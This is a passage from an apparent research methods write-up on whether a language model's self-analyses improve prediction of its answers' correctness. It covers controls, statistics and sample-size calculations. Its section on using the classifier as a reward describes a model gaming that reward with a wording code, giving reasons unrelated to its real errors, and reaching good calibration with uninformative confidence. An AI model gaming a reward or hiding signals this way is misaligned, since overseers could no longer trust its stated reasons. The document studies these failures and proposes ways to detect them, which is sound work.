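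Giving the classifier an analysis of a randomly chosen question should not improve its predictions, so an improvement would point to a mistake in the experiment. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used traces from other questions in a similar way, to measure how closely any trace would resemble a question's answer options through shared vocabulary alone. A more informative version swaps analyses between answers with the same stated confidence, so the swapped text has about the right tone but the wrong reasons. If the swapped analysis helps the classifier as much as the real one does, the classifier is probably relying on tone.

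The other model should receive the same solution and the same prompt. Damani and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to write its analyses in the first person, as if it had produced the solution itself. The same instruction would keep the style similar here. A strong outside model might still write better analyses because it knows more. The researcher should therefore run the comparison in both directions, as in the swap test, include a near-copy of the original model, and separately report results for the questions on which the models disagree.

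In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues took outside explanations only from models that had made the same decision. The same restriction would be useful here, because a model that would have answered 365 can write a good criticism of 366 without information about how the first model works. But the restriction discards many of the errors, so the results with and without it both matter.

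Two further checks show whether the experiment works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in models' behaviour, compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and also includes changes known to have an effect. Here, the experimenter could generate two sets of analyses from the same model, which should predict correctness equally well, and have a model with the answer key write a third. The third set would identify the real faults, so it should greatly improve the classifier's predictions. If it doesn't, a lack of improvement from ordinary analyses is little evidence that they are uninformative.

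An answer key makes that check very easy to pass. A harder check would use two versions of a model that differ mainly in how accurately they report on themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes such a pair, but those models report on preferences, so someone would have to train a similar pair that reports on its errors.

### Other readers and other questions

The gain in Appendix G disappeared at 7 billion parameters, so the test needs classifiers of several sizes, perhaps 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 30 billion. Some should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the answers, to separate the effect of size from the effect of shared knowledge. To show that the gain shrinks with size, the researcher has to test the difference between the gains directly, because a significant gain at 0.5 billion and a non-significant one at 7 billion aren't enough.

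Reader models that receive no training are a useful addition. Mayne and colleagues averaged the predictions of five such models, and their conclusions held when they changed the set of models. An untrained reader can't learn quirks of the dataset, but it may miss clues a trained classifier would use.

Testing on new datasets shows whether the classifier learned something general. The datasets should involve different kinds of mistake, such as missing evidence, false memories and arithmetic slips, because some kinds may be easier for models to describe. Calibration is often worse on new datasets. Xiao and colleagues' classifier, trained on MMLU exam questions, had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, almost the same as one trained on TriviaQA (0.895). But its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the classifier trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to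 0.031. A high ECE on a new dataset is therefore weak evidence that the text doesn't predict correctness, if AUROC stays about the same.

### Comparing the classifiers fairly

All answers and analyses for one question must go into the same part of the data, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier can memorise that a question is hard and appear to have learned from the analysis. Questions about the same passage should also stay together.

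Such groups affect the margin of error too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that standard errors for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, were three times as large once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. For the same reason, ten analyses of one answer don't count as ten independent observations. They reduce the noise from the wording of the analysis, but not from the choice of questions.

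The simplest sound approach is to train the classifiers, freeze them, and test them once on questions not used in training. Many researchers instead use cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. The ten results aren't independent, because the training sets overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that 204 of 210 biomedical studies ignored this. In their simulations, the models were equally good by design, so a valid test would have reported a difference 5% of the time. Standard tests did so about 19% of the time with ten parts, and 77% of the time when the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times.

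This also weakens a result about privileged access. Ashuach and colleagues used paired t-tests across ten such parts to test the self-advantage they found on factual questions. Their correction for the number of comparisons doesn't account for overlapping training sets, so their p-values are probably too small. The differences all pointed the same way for the three smaller models, which is some reassurance.

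Medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, which is whether a new blood marker improves a prediction that already uses older ones. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* warns that comparing the AUROCs of a model with and without the new marker has serious validity problems, and recommends testing the marker within the regression instead. There is no such simple test for a fine-tuned language model. However, *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* finds that the DeLong test, a standard comparison of two AUROCs, is valid if both models are trained and fixed before they are tested on the same new cases. Freezing the classifiers before testing satisfies that condition.

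The researcher reports AUROC, Brier score and ECE for each classifier, with a 95% interval for the difference between classifiers on each metric. A paired bootstrap can supply these intervals. It draws a random sample of test questions, allowing repeats, scores both classifiers on that sample, and records the difference on each metric. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of a metric's differences form its interval. Because both classifiers are scored on the same questions, much of the variation in how hard the samples are cancels out.

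With several model sizes, datasets and controls, some comparisons will look significant by chance. The researcher should name one main comparison in advance, such as the AUROC of the model's own analysis against that of neutral text at 1.5 billion parameters, and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's method to every comparison, not only those a researcher chooses to report. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

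### How many questions?

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. Let θ be the expected AUROC, w the number of wrong answers and c the number of correct ones. Then

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (c − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (w × c)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random wrong answers both look more doubtful than a random correct one. Q₂ is the chance that one random wrong answer looks more doubtful than two random correct ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as

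Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

These expressions assume a particular distribution of scores, but other distributions give similar standard errors.

Suppose the AUROC is about 0.75 and half of 500 answers are correct. Then θ² = 0.5625, Q₁ = 0.75/1.25 = 0.600, and Q₂ = 1.125/1.75 = 0.643. The top of the fraction is

0.1875 + 249 × 0.0375 + 249 × 0.0804 = 29.53

Dividing by 250 × 250 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0217.

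The test depends on the difference between two AUROCs measured on the same questions. If the two estimates have a correlation of r and equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = SE × √(2(1 − r))

With r = 0.6, the standard error is 0.0217 × 0.894 = 0.0194. A gain of 0.03 is then about 1.5 standard errors (0.03/0.0194), less than the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The last column below gives the chance of reaching significance if the true gain is 0.03.

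| Test questions | SE of one AUROC | SE of the difference | Gain of 0.03 in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0217 | 0.0194 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.0154 | 0.0137 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 1,650 | 0.0120 | 0.0107 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 | 3.8 | 97% |

Even with 1,000 questions, the test would miss a real gain of 0.03 about two times in five. With 500, the size of Damani and colleagues' held-out set, it would miss the gain about two times in three. These figures don't account for random variation in training the classifiers.

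An 80% chance of detecting the gain would require about 2,900 questions if the correlation, r, were 0.3, but only about 820 if it were 0.8. Two classifiers that share most of their input may well have a correlation above 0.6, and a small pilot study could estimate it. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) also shows how to calculate r from the correlation between the scores. The sample-size table in the 1982 paper doesn't apply here, because it assumes a separate set of cases for each condition.

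Testing more accurate models requires more questions because they make fewer errors. If 80% of answers are correct and r is 0.6, the test needs about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.03.

Showing that a gain has disappeared is even harder, because a non-significant result may just mean that the sample was small. The researcher has to choose in advance a difference too small to matter, such as 0.02 in AUROC, and show that the 90% interval for the gain lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. If the true gain is zero and r is 0.6, about 4,000 questions give an 80% chance of showing this. The apparent tie at 7 billion parameters in Appendix G therefore does not rule out a modest gain.

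### When the classifier becomes the teacher

If analyses help a classifier predict correctness, developers might be tempted to use the classifier as a source of reward, training a model to write whatever makes the classifier's predictions most accurate. Damani and colleagues describe an earlier, similar method that rewards a speaker model based on how confident a listener model becomes in the speaker's responses.

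Under such a reward, the analysis has to carry information about correctness, but not necessarily in the reasons it gives. The model might learn to begin its analyses of weak answers with "However" and those of sound answers with "Note that", and the classifier would learn to tell them apart by these openings. The analysis would then predict correctness well while listing doubts unrelated to the actual errors.

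There seems to be no direct test of whether this happens to uncertainty reasoning, but work on other explanations shows why it is hard to prevent. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers can't prepare a fixed set of faithful explanations to train on, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model's own decisions and how they change with the input. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains on explanations built around words that influenced the model's prediction. It describes these explanations only as more likely to be judged faithful. A model trained this way learns to satisfy the test for faithfulness, but its explanations may still be unfaithful.

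A model can also satisfy a calibration reward with confidence that carries little information about individual answers. In one of Damani and colleagues' comparisons, training rewarded only calibration and affected only the analysis and the stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the model had an ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of 0.53, so its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 62.0%, and stating 62% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.236, close to its actual score of 0.24.

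Guo and colleagues offer some evidence to the contrary. After they trained a model to state its confidence, the changes inside the network varied by question and predicted how far the stated confidence would differ from the untrained model's. They conclude that the model learned more than a format. But they measured how much the confidence changed, not whether it became more accurate, and they studied numerical confidence rather than written reasons.

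Some precautions could help detect a code. The classifier used for testing should never supply the reward, and should come from a different model family. A separate model can paraphrase each analysis, which should preserve the reasons but disrupt a code based on wording. A large drop in AUROC after paraphrasing would suggest a code, though a careless paraphrase could also cause a drop by losing some of the reasons.

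The modified HotpotQA questions allow a more direct check. If an analysis gives a missing fact as a reason to doubt the answer, the researcher can restore the paragraph containing that fact while keeping the answer the same. The model's new analysis should then either accept the answer or give a different reason for doubt. If it still lists the fact as missing, the analysis isn't responding to the evidence it describes.

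### What each pattern of results would show

The conclusions below assume that the experiment passed its two basic checks: analyses written with the answer key clearly improved prediction, and two sets of analyses from the same model performed equally well. "No gain" means the interval lies within the limits chosen in advance.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The analysis gives no gain over the solution at any classifier size | These readers get no useful extra information from the analysis on these questions |
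| The interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain | The test needs more questions |
| Brier score and ECE improve, but AUROC doesn't | The analysis helps set the level of confidence but doesn't help find errors; recalibration might do as well |
| Neutral text helps as much as the analysis | The gain comes from length or repetition, not from doubts |
| An analysis swapped from an answer with the same stated confidence helps as much | The classifier is using the tone or verdict, not the specific reasons |
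| The analysis helps, but not once the classifier has the stated confidence | The analysis may be useful, but the number already provides what it adds |
| The analysis beats the neutral and swapped texts and still helps alongside the stated confidence | The specific reasons contain useful information about correctness |
| Another model's analysis helps equally | The information is useful, but there is no sign of privileged access |
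| The model's own analysis beats those of other models, including near-copies, in both directions | There is evidence of privileged access |
| Small classifiers gain, large ones don't, and the difference between the gains is significant | The analysis states something that stronger readers can work out from the solution |
| The gain appears only on the training dataset | The classifier learned clues specific to that dataset |
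| A trained model's analysis loses most of its value after a careful paraphrase | The text may predict correctness through a code, so its stated reasons need separate checking |
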